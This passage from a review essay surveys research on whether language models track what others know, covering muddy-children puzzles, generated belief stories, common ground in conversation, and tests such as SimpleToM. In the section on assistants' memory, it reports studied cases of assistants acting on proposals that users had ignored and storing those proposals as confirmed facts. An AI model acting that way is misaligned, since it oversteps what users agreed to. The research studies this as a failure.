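Before the announcement there are four possibilities: both are clean, only Mia is muddy, only Leo is muddy, or both are muddy. The announcement rules out the first. Mia sees that Leo is clean, so she must be muddy, and she says in the first round that she knows. Leo sees that Mia is muddy, so he could be clean or muddy, and he says that he doesn't know. After hearing her answer, he reasons that if he were muddy, Mia would have seen the mud and couldn't have known whether she was muddy too. Mia did know,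 so he must be clean.

A model can solve the puzzle without considering what anyone sees if it has learned a simple pattern. When *k* children are muddy and the father announces that at least *q* are, the muddy children first know they are muddy in round *k* − *q* + 1, and the clean children know they are clean one round later. Here *k* and *q* are both 1, so Mia knows in round 1 and Leo knows in round 2.

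In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) changed the puzzles in two ways to separate the shortcut from the reasoning. They replaced muddy children and other classic settings with new ones, such as gymnasts who know one another's results but not their own. They also wrote versions in which each participant sees only a random selection of the others, so the formula no longer works. Each puzzle had ten participants.

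The table shows each model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often its "yes" and "no" answers are right with how many of the correct answers it finds.

| | Classic setting, all others visible | New setting, all others visible | Classic setting, some visible | New setting, some visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-235B (thinking)** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
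| **GPT-5** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

When all the participants could see each other, changing the puzzle's setting hardly affected the scores, so the models weren't just reciting memorised text. The scores collapsed when participants could see only some of the others. Gabay and colleagues infer that the models recognise a type of puzzle and apply its usual solution, which is more flexible than memorisation but still isn't reasoning about who can know what. GPT-5's results fit this explanation well. It did worse when the setting was a classic one, perhaps because the familiar story misled it.

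But the harder puzzles also take far more work. In each one, at least 8 of the 10 participants are known to have some trait, such as being muddy, which leaves 56 possibilities to check over several rounds. A model that understood the reasoning could still lose track, and the study doesn't report how well people do. The official solution also assumes that everyone knows who can see whom, which isn't in the prompt. And GPT-5-nano's score of 0.08 is so far below guessing that the model probably answered "I don't know" most of the time, which was never correct. That would mean it failed to work out the answer, but wouldn't suggest that it was following a familiar pattern.

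Gabay and colleagues left five other models out of the main comparison because those models scored near chance on the ordinary muddy-children puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 46%. The models had to give their answer before any explanation, which probably lowered the scores of those that weren't reasoning beforehand.

### Searching for stories that models get wrong

Researchers who alter stories by hand can test only the changes they think of. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) automated the search in *Explore Theory-of-Mind* with a program called ExploreToM. It builds stories from a fixed set of actions, such as entering a room, moving an object, telling someone something in private, or watching in secret. For each action, the researchers wrote code that updates where everything is and what each character believes, so the program can compute the right answers without a language model.

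The program then looks for sequences of actions that a particular model gets wrong. It extends a story by three actions at a time, puts questions to the model, and continues from the most promising versions, which are those with the lowest value of

f(*s*) = g(*s*) + h(*s*)

Here g(*s*) is the model's accuracy on the story so far, and h(*s*) is a penalty for stories that seem unlikely to meet set requirements, such as the number of characters. ExploreToM uses a version of A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route between two points, to search for stories that the model answers questions about poorly.

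With the hardest set of actions for each model, GPT-4o answered 9% of first-order questions correctly, and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B answered none. The program chose these stories for their difficulty, so the figures show that the models fail on some stories but don't measure how often they fail in general. With the easiest actions, both models scored 75% or more. A human check of 100 questions agreed with the program's answers on 99, so errors in the answer key don't explain the low scores.

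About half of the questions had the same answer whichever character they asked about. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the rest, so differences between characters weren't the main source of error. Sclar and colleagues attribute the errors to weak entity tracking, meaning that the models lost track of where things were, which is a failure of reading more than of theory of mind. But a model that expects somebody to be wrong would also do worst when everyone agrees, so the pattern fits the script explanation too.

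The researchers also fine-tuned the small Llama 3.1 8B, giving it further training on about 80,000 questions and answers based on ExploreToM's stories. Its score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, a benchmark of computer-generated Sally-Anne stories, and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM. It also handled more characters and longer sequences of actions than its training data contained. Its score stayed near zero on FANToM, which uses much longer texts.

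So the training taught the model something that carried over to new stories of a similar kind, but not to everything that requires tracking beliefs. A high benchmark score may therefore prove little about what a model has learned. Ullman had declined to publish a systematic generator of altered stories because developers could train a model on its output until it passed, and nobody would know any more about what the model had learned.

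Sclar and colleagues also found that in at least 78% of the simple stories they generated at random, all the characters shared the same beliefs about everything the questions covered. Fine-tuning helped most when characters in the training stories held different beliefs. Much human writing, such as news reports, may give a model little practice at keeping people's beliefs apart, which would weaken the claim that models pick up belief tracking from ordinary text.

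### How much a failure proves

Ullman argues that failures should count for more than successes. Suppose a machine answers 100 easy multiplications such as 5 × 5 correctly, then fails completely on 213 × 261. People would suspect that it had memorised the easy answers, rather than average the results and call it 99% successful at multiplying. Shapira and colleagues go further, holding that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task doesn't have theory of mind in general.

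People wouldn't pass that test. They got 17% of Trott's simple stories wrong, and the verb "thinks" swayed their answers. Strachan and colleagues found that people also failed half of the altered stories. Someone who makes these mistakes may still be able to track what others know, just as someone who gets 213 × 261 wrong in their head may still know how to multiply.

The direction of the errors is more informative than the fact that they occur. A model following a familiar script should make the same mistake repeatedly, whereas slips and distractions should produce mistakes of all kinds. GPT-4's score of zero on transparent containers and ChatGPT's answer about the ring both look like the result of following a script. Even then, Strachan and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether a model, or a person, stuck to the familiar script or overlooked a physical detail such as transparency.

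Much of this evidence is also old. Ullman, Shapira and Pi tested models from 2023 or earlier, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024. Failures are harder to find now than they were in 2023, but models haven't entirely stopped relying on scripts. Even the reasoning models that de Haan and colleagues tested did badly on some altered stories.

Ullman anticipated that later models might pass his altered stories too, and he argues that doubt would still be reasonable. It isn't rude to ignore a recorded message that wishes people a nice day, because they know that a simple device produced the words. People judge a speaker by the process behind the words as well as the words themselves. Kosinski takes the opposite position, that behaviour is what matters in practice. If Ullman is right, no number of correct answers about Ben and Dev could settle whether a model tracks what they know without evidence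 of how it arrives at those answers.

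## The case from research on common ground and discourse

Defenders and sceptics both judge models by their answers about one person's beliefs at a time, such as what Ben thinks or what Ana thinks Ben thinks. Researchers who study conversation argue that people talking to each other rely on what they mutually take as shared, so a list of private beliefs isn't enough.

By the evening of the launch meeting, for example, Ana and Dev both know the launch is on Friday. Suppose Dev emails Ana that he'll be back "the day before the launch". He means Thursday, but Ana thinks he still has the old date, so she expects him on Tuesday. Dev could have foreseen this, because he knows nobody saw him read the minutes. They misunderstand each other even though they both know the new date, because it isn't common ground between them.

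### What makes a fact common ground

Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, defines the idea by nesting. A proposition φ is common ground in a group if everyone accepts φ for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on:

CG(φ) = A(φ) and B(A(φ)) and B(B(A(φ))) and so on

Here A means "everyone in the group accepts that" and B means "everyone in the group believes that". Ana and Dev meet the first condition but not the second, because Ana doesn't believe that Dev accepts Friday.

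Stalnaker uses "accept" because people sometimes go along with things they don't believe. For example, Alice tells Bob at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows the man's glass holds Perrier, but he also knows who she means, so he doesn't correct her. For the rest of the conversation, they both treat the man as the martini drinker. A record of Bob's beliefs about the drink would not show that he accepts this description.

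Each participant has their own idea of what the common ground is, and Stalnaker calls a context "defective" when any of these ideas is wrong. Ben's conversations with Ana are defective after the meeting because he takes a Wednesday launch for granted and assumes she does too. A remark about working late on Tuesday would reveal the defect to her.

Clark and Marshall, in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981), explain why the chain of conditions can't stop early. In one of their stories, Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that the Roxy cinema is showing *A Day at the Races*. The late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Bob circles the correction, and Ann later sees the correction and his circle, but Bob doesn't know that she has. Ann now knows which film is on, and she knows that Bob knows. Yet if she asks him about tonight's film at the Roxy, he will probably think she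 means *A Day at the Races*. Dev was in Ann's position when he wrote his email. Clark and Marshall then give stories in which more of the conditions hold and the question still fails, and they show how to construct such a story for any number of these conditions.

Taken literally, this means that Ann must check infinitely many conditions before she can mention a film, though people manage it in seconds. Clark and Marshall think people normally look for evidence that settles every layer at once, though they concede that checking only the first few layers would seldom go wrong. For example, if Ann and Bob sit facing each other with a lit candle between them, each sees the candle and sees the other looking at it. If each assumes that the other is attentive and rational, they could work out as many layers as they liked, so they don't need to go through the layers at all.

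More generally, two people mutually know that *p* if there is some state of affairs G such that:

1. both have reason to believe that G holds;
2. G indicates to both that each has reason to believe that G holds;
3. G indicates to both that *p*.

Ana telling Chloe the news across a table meets all three conditions. Dev reading the minutes alone fails the first, because Ana has no reason to believe that he read them. Dev's mistake about Ben fits the same account, because the minutes seemed to give Dev good evidence that all three had heard the news together.

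Clark and Marshall suggest that people store mutual knowledge as a single item and derive the layers only when they need them, which keeps the record compact. A group of *n* people contains 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 subgroups of two or more, counting the whole group, so the four-person launch team contains 11. In the morning, Wednesday is common ground in all 11. By the evening it is common ground in none of them, and Friday is common ground only between Ana and Chloe.

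A defender of the first view could reply that this adds little, since Stalnaker builds common ground out of individual attitudes. A complete record of who witnessed whose access would be enough to work out most of the common ground. But a model that tracks only who has the date would treat Ana and Dev the same way as Ana and Chloe, and would misinterpret Dev's email.

### How people add to it

Everyone present can see a candle on a table, but they can easily mishear or ignore words. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) quotes a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan hadn't succeeded in asking his question until Barbara showed that she had understood it.

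They call what Alan and Barbara do here *grounding*. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. They continue until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. Gossiping requires less precise understanding than reading out a phone number.

Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as an "uh huh", a nod, a reply that fits, or a listener who keeps looking at them. They reject the idea that speakers can assume understanding unless somebody objects. If Chloe emails Ben that the launch is now on Friday and hears nothing, she shouldn't yet treat the new date as common ground, because he may not have opened the email.

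### Discourse as a file

The linguist Irene Heim, in *File Change Semantics and the Familiarity Theory of Definiteness* (1983), compared following a discourse to keeping a card file. Take the sentences "A tester found a bug. She reported it." The first opens a card for the tester and another for the bug, and the second adds a line to each. On this theory, the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to the file:

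old file + sentence = new file

A reader of the launch story needs more than one such file. The reader's own file should list the launch for Friday. The file for what all four colleagues took as shared listed Wednesday at first and now lists no day.

Language models are good at keeping the reader's own record of what is true in a story, at least when the text is short. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, tested this with brief stories about someone tidying a room. In an easy one, Lila puts a bookmark in a bag and then moves it to a drawer. The hardest involve four objects and four places. One version of the test compared the probabilities that models assigned to two continuations, one with the object in the right place and one with it in the wrong place.

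On that version, people scored 89% on the easiest stories and 76% on the hardest ones they saw, averaging 79%. Accuracy among the Pythia models, a family built for open research, rose from 54% at 70 million parameters to 90% at 12 billion, and the 410-million-parameter model matched people. Two much larger models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, stayed close to 100% at every level of difficulty. When the researchers replaced the objects with invented words such as "kel", accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points, so the models weren't just guessing from where people usually keep such objects.

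The 48 human participants had only 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer, which probably lowered their scores. A bigger limitation for studying who knows what is that each sample story has only one character, who makes every move, so the reader's record of the story never differs from the character's beliefs. The results still make it less likely that weak entity tracking explains failures on short, simple false-belief stories, though it may explain GPT-4o's errors on the harder ones found by Sclar and colleagues' program.

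Models do much worse when the information comes from a conversation. For *Frame of Reference*, Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 questions about recorded dialogues. In some of the dialogues, two people wander through separate rooms and try to find each other by describing what they see. A question might ask for the colour of the sofa in "the second house that I visited", and changing "I" to "you" changes whose route the model has to recall. Other questions concern things a speaker only implied. For instance, if one speaker asks whether the other can see a pink towel, the listener can infer that the first speaker has been in a bathroom with one.

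Given the whole dialogue, the best model scored 56% on its best type of question. Most models did worst on questions about implied information, where none exceeded 40%, while people scored 87.5% in a validation study. Mohapatra and colleagues tested only open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, so the largest models may do better.

### Mutual belief in real phone calls

Those questions test whether a model can use common ground, but not whether it knows what each speaker takes the common ground to be. To study this, Markowska, Taghizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Common Ground*, labelled four unscripted phone calls between friends or relatives. They labelled each statement separately for each speaker, because each has only their own idea of what the two share. One label recorded whether the speaker thought the statement certainly true, possibly true or certainly false,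 or expressed no belief. Another recorded whether the speaker took it as newly added to the common ground, already part of it, or rejected.

In one call, speaker A asks whether B has been "leading the life of Reilly", meaning living in comfort. A thinks this is possible, and B knows it's false. B can probably guess what A thinks, but B can't treat the statement as rejected yet, because B knows that A doesn't know B's view. When B answers no, both speakers reject the statement, and its opposite enters the common ground for both. Trained annotators applied these labels fairly consistently, with an agreement score of 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

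Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues (2024), in *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours*, turned the labels into COMMON-TOM, a set of 7,374 yes-or-no questions. One question is whether B believes that A believes B certainly hasn't stopped smoking. They used three of the calls for training and the fourth for testing. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each belief order.

| | First order | Second order | Third order | All |
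|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random guessing** | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 50.4 |
| **GPT-4** | 65.5 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 63.4 |
| **Mistral-7B, after training on the task** | 64.8 | 63.9 | 63.2 | 64.0 |
| **System with an explicit belief record** | 70.4 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 71.0 |
| **People** | 85.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |

The system in the fourth row uses a language model only to label what each speaker believes about a statement. It then applies fixed rules to work out the common ground and answer the questions. Its score doesn't fall as nesting deepens, which fits Clark and Marshall's suggestion that someone who correctly identifies the common ground can derive the nested layers from it. But Soubki and colleagues used the same rules to produce the answer key, which gives this system an advantage over the others.

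The human score comes from two graduate students and 60 questions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 88%. GPT-4's score falls below that range, though it was given only five utterances on either side of the one it was asked about. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and the test was small, covering a single phone call.

Training made Mistral-7B much more consistent but only slightly more accurate. Accuracy rose from 61% for the ready-made version to 64%, while the share of statements on which the model got every question right rose from 20% to 61%. After training, when the model got one question about a statement wrong, it usually got all of them wrong. This pattern would be expected if the model assigns each statement one status and derives all its answers from it, even when that status is wrong.

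### A searcher and a director

Friends talking on the phone have much of their common ground before the call, but people who work together on a new task have to build more of it as they go. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) used recordings of pairs doing a search task. A searcher walks through a building looking for coloured boxes, while a director elsewhere gives guidance by audio from a faulty map. Three models read transcripts of six such dialogues, totalling 1,142 utterances, and updated a record of both people's beliefs, goals and commitments after each utterance. Two students did the same from the transcripts, and another pair made a reference version using video from the searcher's headcam as well.

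The students and the models differed most clearly in how many beliefs they recorded that the reference version neither confirmed nor contradicted. Across the six dialogues, the students' transcript-only record contained 233 of these, compared with 446 for Google's Gemma, 645 for OpenAI's o3-mini and 1,510 for Claude Sonnet 4. The models tended to add plausible beliefs that nothing in the dialogue supported.

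These counts are rough because language models produced them. Each model compared its own record with the reference, and Claude checked the students' record. In a manual check of one dialogue, 88% of the discrepancies o3-mini reported were real, compared with only 52% of those Claude reported in the students' record. A model that writes more also has more chances to be wrong.

The study also counts "belief contradictions", cases where the searcher and director hold opposing beliefs. The students had 958, more than any model. But a searcher in the building and a director with a faulty map can really disagree about where a box is, and a good record should include that disagreement.

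### Agreements in an assistant's memory

When a model is a participant in a conversation, it has to do some of the grounding itself. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh et al., 2024) found that models of the time did less of this than people, asking fewer clarifying questions and giving fewer acknowledgments. The models tended to presume common ground instead of building it.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, studied what happens to agreements once an assistant has stored a conversation in memory. In one scenario, an assistant offers to decline all future sales pitches without asking. The user agrees in one version of the history and changes the subject in another. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second. It scores a point only if it gets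 both right, so an assistant that always acts or always asks scores nothing.

The researchers built 160 scenarios like this and tested smaller, cheaper models from four developers: GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Flash. Given the full conversation history, the models got between 3% and 14% of the pairs right. The best result with any of four memory systems was 23%. Two of those systems had scored about 75% on existing tests of remembering users' preferences or keeping facts about them up to date.

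The low scores reflect more than one kind of failure. Using a memory system called Mem0, Qwen failed 87% of the pairs but acted on 26% of the proposals that users had ignored. In the other failed pairs, it must have either failed to act on an accepted proposal or neither acted on nor asked about an ignored one.

Still, with the full history, the models were 23 to 44 percentage points more likely to take an action if they had suggested it and been ignored than if they had never suggested it. Memory can make this worse. Chen and colleagues examined two complete assistants, Hermes and OpenJarvis, and found that when the assistants kept an ignored proposal in memory, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86% to 100% of the time.

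Clark and Brennan's theory doesn't quite cover this case, because grounding in their sense establishes that someone has understood, and a user who ignores an offer may have understood it. Real conversations are also less clear-cut than the test. In ChatGPT conversations that Chen and colleagues examined, users did not respond to 24% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41% only implicitly.

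As a remedy, the researchers built a ledger that lists each arrangement, who proposed it, whether the user accepted it and where it applies. The assistant checks its actions against the ledger before doing anything consequential. With the full history, the ledger and checks raised the share of correct pairs from 6% to 56% for DeepSeek and from 13% to 49% for Qwen. Some of the gain may come from the checks alone. When Chen and colleagues kept the checks and removed the ledger, DeepSeek did worse with one memory system, but Qwen did not do significantly worse.

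### Facts, and the people for whom they are established

A model with 410 million parameters can keep track of a bookmark in a story as well as people can, but far larger models struggle to say what two speakers on a phone call take as shared. One possible explanation is that models update facts about the world well but don't reliably record for whom a fact is established. The phone calls also differ from the bookmark stories in length, untidiness and how much a reader has to infer, and any of these differences could also explain the gap.

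Keysar argued in *Unconfounding Common Ground* (1997) that a fair test must keep the information the same and vary only whether it is common ground. Chen and colleagues' paired histories come closest to this, because the proposal and the later request are identical in both and only the user's response differs. Models that remembered the proposal usually failed to act differently in the two cases, which is the strongest evidence here for the contrast.

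The source of the failure is less clear. Chen and colleagues attribute 71% of errors with the full history to the choice of action, because the evidence was there for the model to use. But a model can have evidence and not work out what it means. When the researchers told DeepSeek which proposals the user had accepted and let it reason, it got 73% of pairs right, compared with 16% when it reasoned from the full history. DeepSeek could mostly act on the status of an agreement when told what it was. It probably struggled more to recognise that status from the conversation, though the shorter input may also have helped.

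### What a transcript leaves out

Defenders of the models can reasonably reply that some of this evidence reflects what transcripts leave out. People establish common ground partly by nodding, looking at each other and changing their tone of voice, and a transcript contains almost none of that. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz's students often diverged from the video-based record when they worked from text alone. Some of what they missed, such as a box that the searcher saw but didn't mention, was impossible to infer from the words.

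Video and audio alone don't solve the problem, however. *TRACE* (VanderHoeven, Bhalla and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that processes video and audio of three people working out the weights of coloured blocks. It combines their speech with where they point and look, and keeps separate lists of open questions, evidence that someone has offered, and facts that the group has accepted. The lists were scored from 0 to 1 on how well they matched the correct ones. Across four groups, the list of open questions scored between 0.35 and 0.74. The list of accepted facts scored 0 in three groups and 0.21 in the fourth.

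Giving the system perfect information about gestures barely changed its scores for accepted facts. It often detected what people had claimed but missed that the others had agreed. VanderHoeven and colleagues chose components fast enough to run live, so a stronger system might do better with the same signals.

Missing sights and sounds can't explain the failures with assistants' agreements, because those conversations took place entirely in writing. The text that the models read included the user's acceptance or the change of subject.

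## The case that models infer what others know but fail to use it

In Chen and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek probably struggled most to recognise what a user had agreed to. The fourth view places the weakness later, in using what the model has inferred. On this view, a model can work out that Ben still has the old launch date, and reports this when asked, but doesn't use it when predicting what Ben will do or deciding what to tell him. Keysar thought his readers could likewise work out what June knew but didn't use it when they judged how she would take Mark's remark.

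If models infer what others know but fail to use it, they should do well on explicit questions about what a character knows and worse on applied questions about the same character in the same story. Their wrong answers should tend to reflect what the model has read, consistent with the curse of knowledge. Pointing out what the character knows should fix most of these errors.

### Mary and the mouldy crisps

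*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this contrast. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The explicit question is whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould. She isn't, because nobody can see into a sealed can, but the story leaves this to be inferred. The behaviour question is whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould. The judgment question states that she paid and asks whether that was reasonable, which it was, since she had no way of knowing about the mould.

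The judgment question is the most demanding. To answer it, a reader has to work out what Mary knows, predict what a person who knows only that would do, and compare that prediction with what she did. The wording gives no hint that her knowledge matters.

The test has 1,147 stories, each with three questions. The stories cover ten kinds of situation in which people often lack information, such as second-hand sales, locked phones and unethical acts that nobody saw. Gu and colleagues had language models write 3,600 candidate stories and kept only those that all three human checkers judged valid. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", which might signal to a model that somebody's knowledge is at issue.

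The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 50%.

| | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| **Llama 3.1 405B** | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| **o1** | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| **GPT-5** | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| **o1-preview** | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

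The last four, which are reasoning models, did better on judgment than the others, but GPT-5 still scored below chance. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Setting o1 to a higher reasoning effort raised its applied scores by less than two points, and the earlier o1-preview easily beat o1.

The scores far below 50% are the most informative, because a confused model would score near chance. GPT-4o called sensible behaviour unreasonable about 85% of the time, consistently treating Mary as if she knew what the reader knows. On a sample of 50 stories, people's accuracy fell much less from the awareness questions to the judgment questions.

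The near-perfect awareness scores are less impressive than they look, though, because the main character is unaware in every story, so a model that always answers "no" would score 100%. Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters scored 92%, while the three-billion version scored 62%, which is hard to explain unless the smaller model was answering "no" by default. The larger models probably do more than default to "no", since GPT-4 shifted its answers in Strachan and colleagues' stories when a remark suggested that the speaker knew. But SimpleToM by itself can't show that a model inferred Mary's ignorance from the sealed can.

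A model might also take "reasonable" in the judgment question to mean that buying mouldy crisps is a good idea, whatever Mary knew. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three models, and none scored above 30% on any version, so the low scores aren't due to one particular phrasing. The behaviour question doesn't have this ambiguity, and the gap there is still 30 points or more for most of the large models.

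Scores also varied a lot between situations. In stories about healthcare products, models predicted behaviour almost as well as they judged awareness. A model that couldn't infer behaviour from beliefs should have failed there too.

### Acting on impossible knowledge

Language models wrote SimpleToM's stories, which are two sentences long. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started from 500 stories by human writers, then shortened and edited them with the help of GPT-5 and human checkers.

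In one question, Mark throws a stick for his dog Rufus in a park. Out of Mark's sight, Rufus stops beside a person who is bleeding and barely conscious. Mark calls the dog, but it doesn't come back. Will he look for Rufus or phone for an ambulance? The correct answer is that he will look for Rufus, because he doesn't know about the injured person. Each of the 500 questions offers one action that fits what the character knows and another that fits what only the reader knows.

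The other task reverses this by having a model read a story of about 600 words and decide whether any character acts on knowledge they could not have, for example by using a stranger's name when they first meet. Half of the 1,000 stories contain such an error.

| | Predicting the next action (% correct) | Judging whether a story contains impossible knowledge (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 92 | 76 |
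| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 69 | 68 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 67 | 57 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 61 | 60 |
| **GPT-5** | 58 | 58 |
| **GPT-4o** | 49 | 51 |

Some models with middling scores in the last column were strongly biased toward accepting or rejecting stories. GPT-4o accepted 92% of the sound stories but caught only 10% of the faulty ones. Gemini 3 Pro caught 86% of the faulty stories but accepted only 28% of the sound ones.

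Neither task required the models to state what the character knows, so the scores don't show whether the models had worked it out. A follow-up gives better evidence for the fourth view. When Yang and colleagues told the models to focus on what each character knows, average accuracy rose by 14.8 percentage points on the next-action task, where the best model reached 85%, and by 12.6 points on the impossible-knowledge task.

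The researchers also asked models to point to the sentences that contained the error, and scored their overlap with the correct sentences from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.12 on the faulty stories. Highlighting both the impossible action and the sentence that gave the reader the information raised this to 0.30. When the researchers also told it to consider what the character could know, it scored 0.61. Finding the relevant lines in a long story was therefore only part of the problem, because GPT-5.4 could still fail to compare them when both were highlighted.

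The human scores come from only two people, who answered 50 questions per task. If each score reflects 50 answers, the true figure for next actions could plausibly be from 81% to 97%. That range is clearly above every model's score without the hint, but not above the best model's score with it. For impossible knowledge, the range is roughly 63% to 86%, which includes Claude's score.

The errors about Mark may also have a more charitable explanation. Writers seldom mention a bleeding stranger for no reason, so a reader will expect Mark to find the person and call for help. The question "What will Mark do next?" is about the step before that, but a model trained to continue stories may skip ahead. In that case it has misread the question but may still be tracking what Mark knows.

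### What reminders repair

Gu and colleagues tried several ways to close the gap on SimpleToM. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models they tested.

| Help given | GPT-4o, behaviour | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | GPT-4o, judgment | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5 | 67.0 | 15.3 | 24.9 |
| Told to think step by step | 62.8 | 77.2 | 39.2 | 39.4 |
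| Reminded of its own answer about awareness | 82.8 | 96.9 | 42.2 | 84.1 |
| Told to think step by step about what each person is aware of | 87.4 | 92.7 | 86.7 | 77.8 |
| The last two together | 93.5 | 96.9 | 94.7 | 96.5 |

One of GPT-4o's answers shows why a general instruction to think helped so little. In the scenario, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box. GPT-4o's step-by-step answer mentioned the snake, gave safety as the neighbour's main concern, and predicted that the neighbour would call animal control. It didn't address whether the neighbour knew about the snake. When GPT-4o was instructed to consider what each person was aware of, its answer noted that the neighbour didn't know.

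The reminder is the most interesting repair because it only repeats the model's own earlier answer. Claude had already said that Mary was unaware, and seeing that answer again raised its judgment score by 59 points. It could evidently judge her behaviour once it was reminded that she was unaware.

But the model also learns from the reminder that Mary's awareness is relevant to the question, and noticing this unprompted is much of what the behaviour and judgment questions test. An onlooker at the supermarket would have to predict what Mary will do without first being asked whether she knows about the mould. A model that needs the reminder has part of the ability, but it doesn't notice that Mary's awareness matters when nobody points it out.

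### Missing capacity or unused competence

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) compares two hypotheses. One is that models lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to a prediction. The other is that they have the relevant knowledge but don't consistently apply it. If the second is right, the remedy is only to draw out a competence that models already have, rather than to build a missing one.

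They measure the problem as a difference in accuracy:

gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

For Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleToM, this is 99.4 − 27.5 = 71.9 percentage points. They then compared three kinds of help: Gu and colleagues' reminder, a few solved questions included in the prompt as worked examples, and training on those same solved questions. For the third, they trained a small add-on to the model's network for a few steps before each test question and reset it afterwards.

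This training pushes up the probability of the right answer relative to the alternatives. If *s* is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer, the quantity to minimise, averaged over the solved questions, is

loss = −log( exp(*s* of the correct answer) / sum of exp(*s*) over all the answer options )

Without help, Llama predicted behaviour correctly 28.9% of the time. Weight updates alone raised this to 37.1%, the reminder to 63.2%, worked examples to 66.0%, and the reminder with weight updates to 69.7%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require changing the model's weights, as one would expect if the model already had the ability but didn't use it.

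The worked examples that more than doubled Llama's score on behaviour cut its score on judgment from 26.2% to 14.0%. If Llama had started to use what it had inferred about each character, both scores should have risen. It may instead have learned something narrower from the examples, such as which kind of answer tends to be right. This is a real risk on SimpleToM because the correct prediction is always the action an unaware person would take, and the correct judgment is always "reasonable". Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that their results with examples from other kinds of situation don't rule this out.

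The best form of help also depended on the model. On OpenToM, a test with longer stories, worked examples raised Llama's score from 42.5% to 56.4%, while weight updates raised it only to 43.1%. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-20B, worked examples lowered the score from 35.6% to 28.9%, and weight updates left it about the same.

Another comparison tested whether the add-on was learning from the answers or only becoming familiar with the stories. On Hi-ToM, training it on the answers raised Llama's accuracy from 41.4% to 54.4%. Training it to predict the words of the same stories, without the answers, did not change Llama's accuracy. So the improvement came from outside information about which answers were correct.

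The best evidence for a missing capacity comes from DynToM, which asks how characters' mental states relate to each other and change from scene to scene. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table of the correct mental states. On questions with seven or eight options, accuracy rose only from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen2.5 7B, from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama, and from 13.0% to 14.5% for GPT-oss. Better instructions for reading the table might have helped, so this doesn't prove that the models lack the capacity, but it does show that reminding them of the mental states doesn't always solve the problem.

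All three models are small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and the multiple-choice format may matter a good deal. Gu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write its answers, and it scored 88% on awareness, 39% on behaviour and 55% on judgment. Saxena and colleagues used the same model and stories but compared the probabilities it gave to the answer options, and got 99%, 29% and 26%. The size of the gap depended heavily on how the researchers obtained the answers.

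### Hiding what a character missed

If a model's own knowledge distorts its predictions, one remedy is to remove that knowledge before it answers. Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Think Twice* with a method called SimToM, which draws on simulation theory, the idea in cognitive science that people understand others by imagining themselves in their position.

Suppose a woman fills a cup with whole milk, and a man replaces it with oat milk while she isn't looking. She adds cinnamon, and the customer gets the drink. What does she believe she served? SimToM uses two separate prompts:

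1. The model reads the whole story and lists the events that the woman knows about. The swap should drop out.
2. The model sees only this shortened story and answers the question. Since the text now mentions no oat milk, the answer is whole milk with cinnamon.

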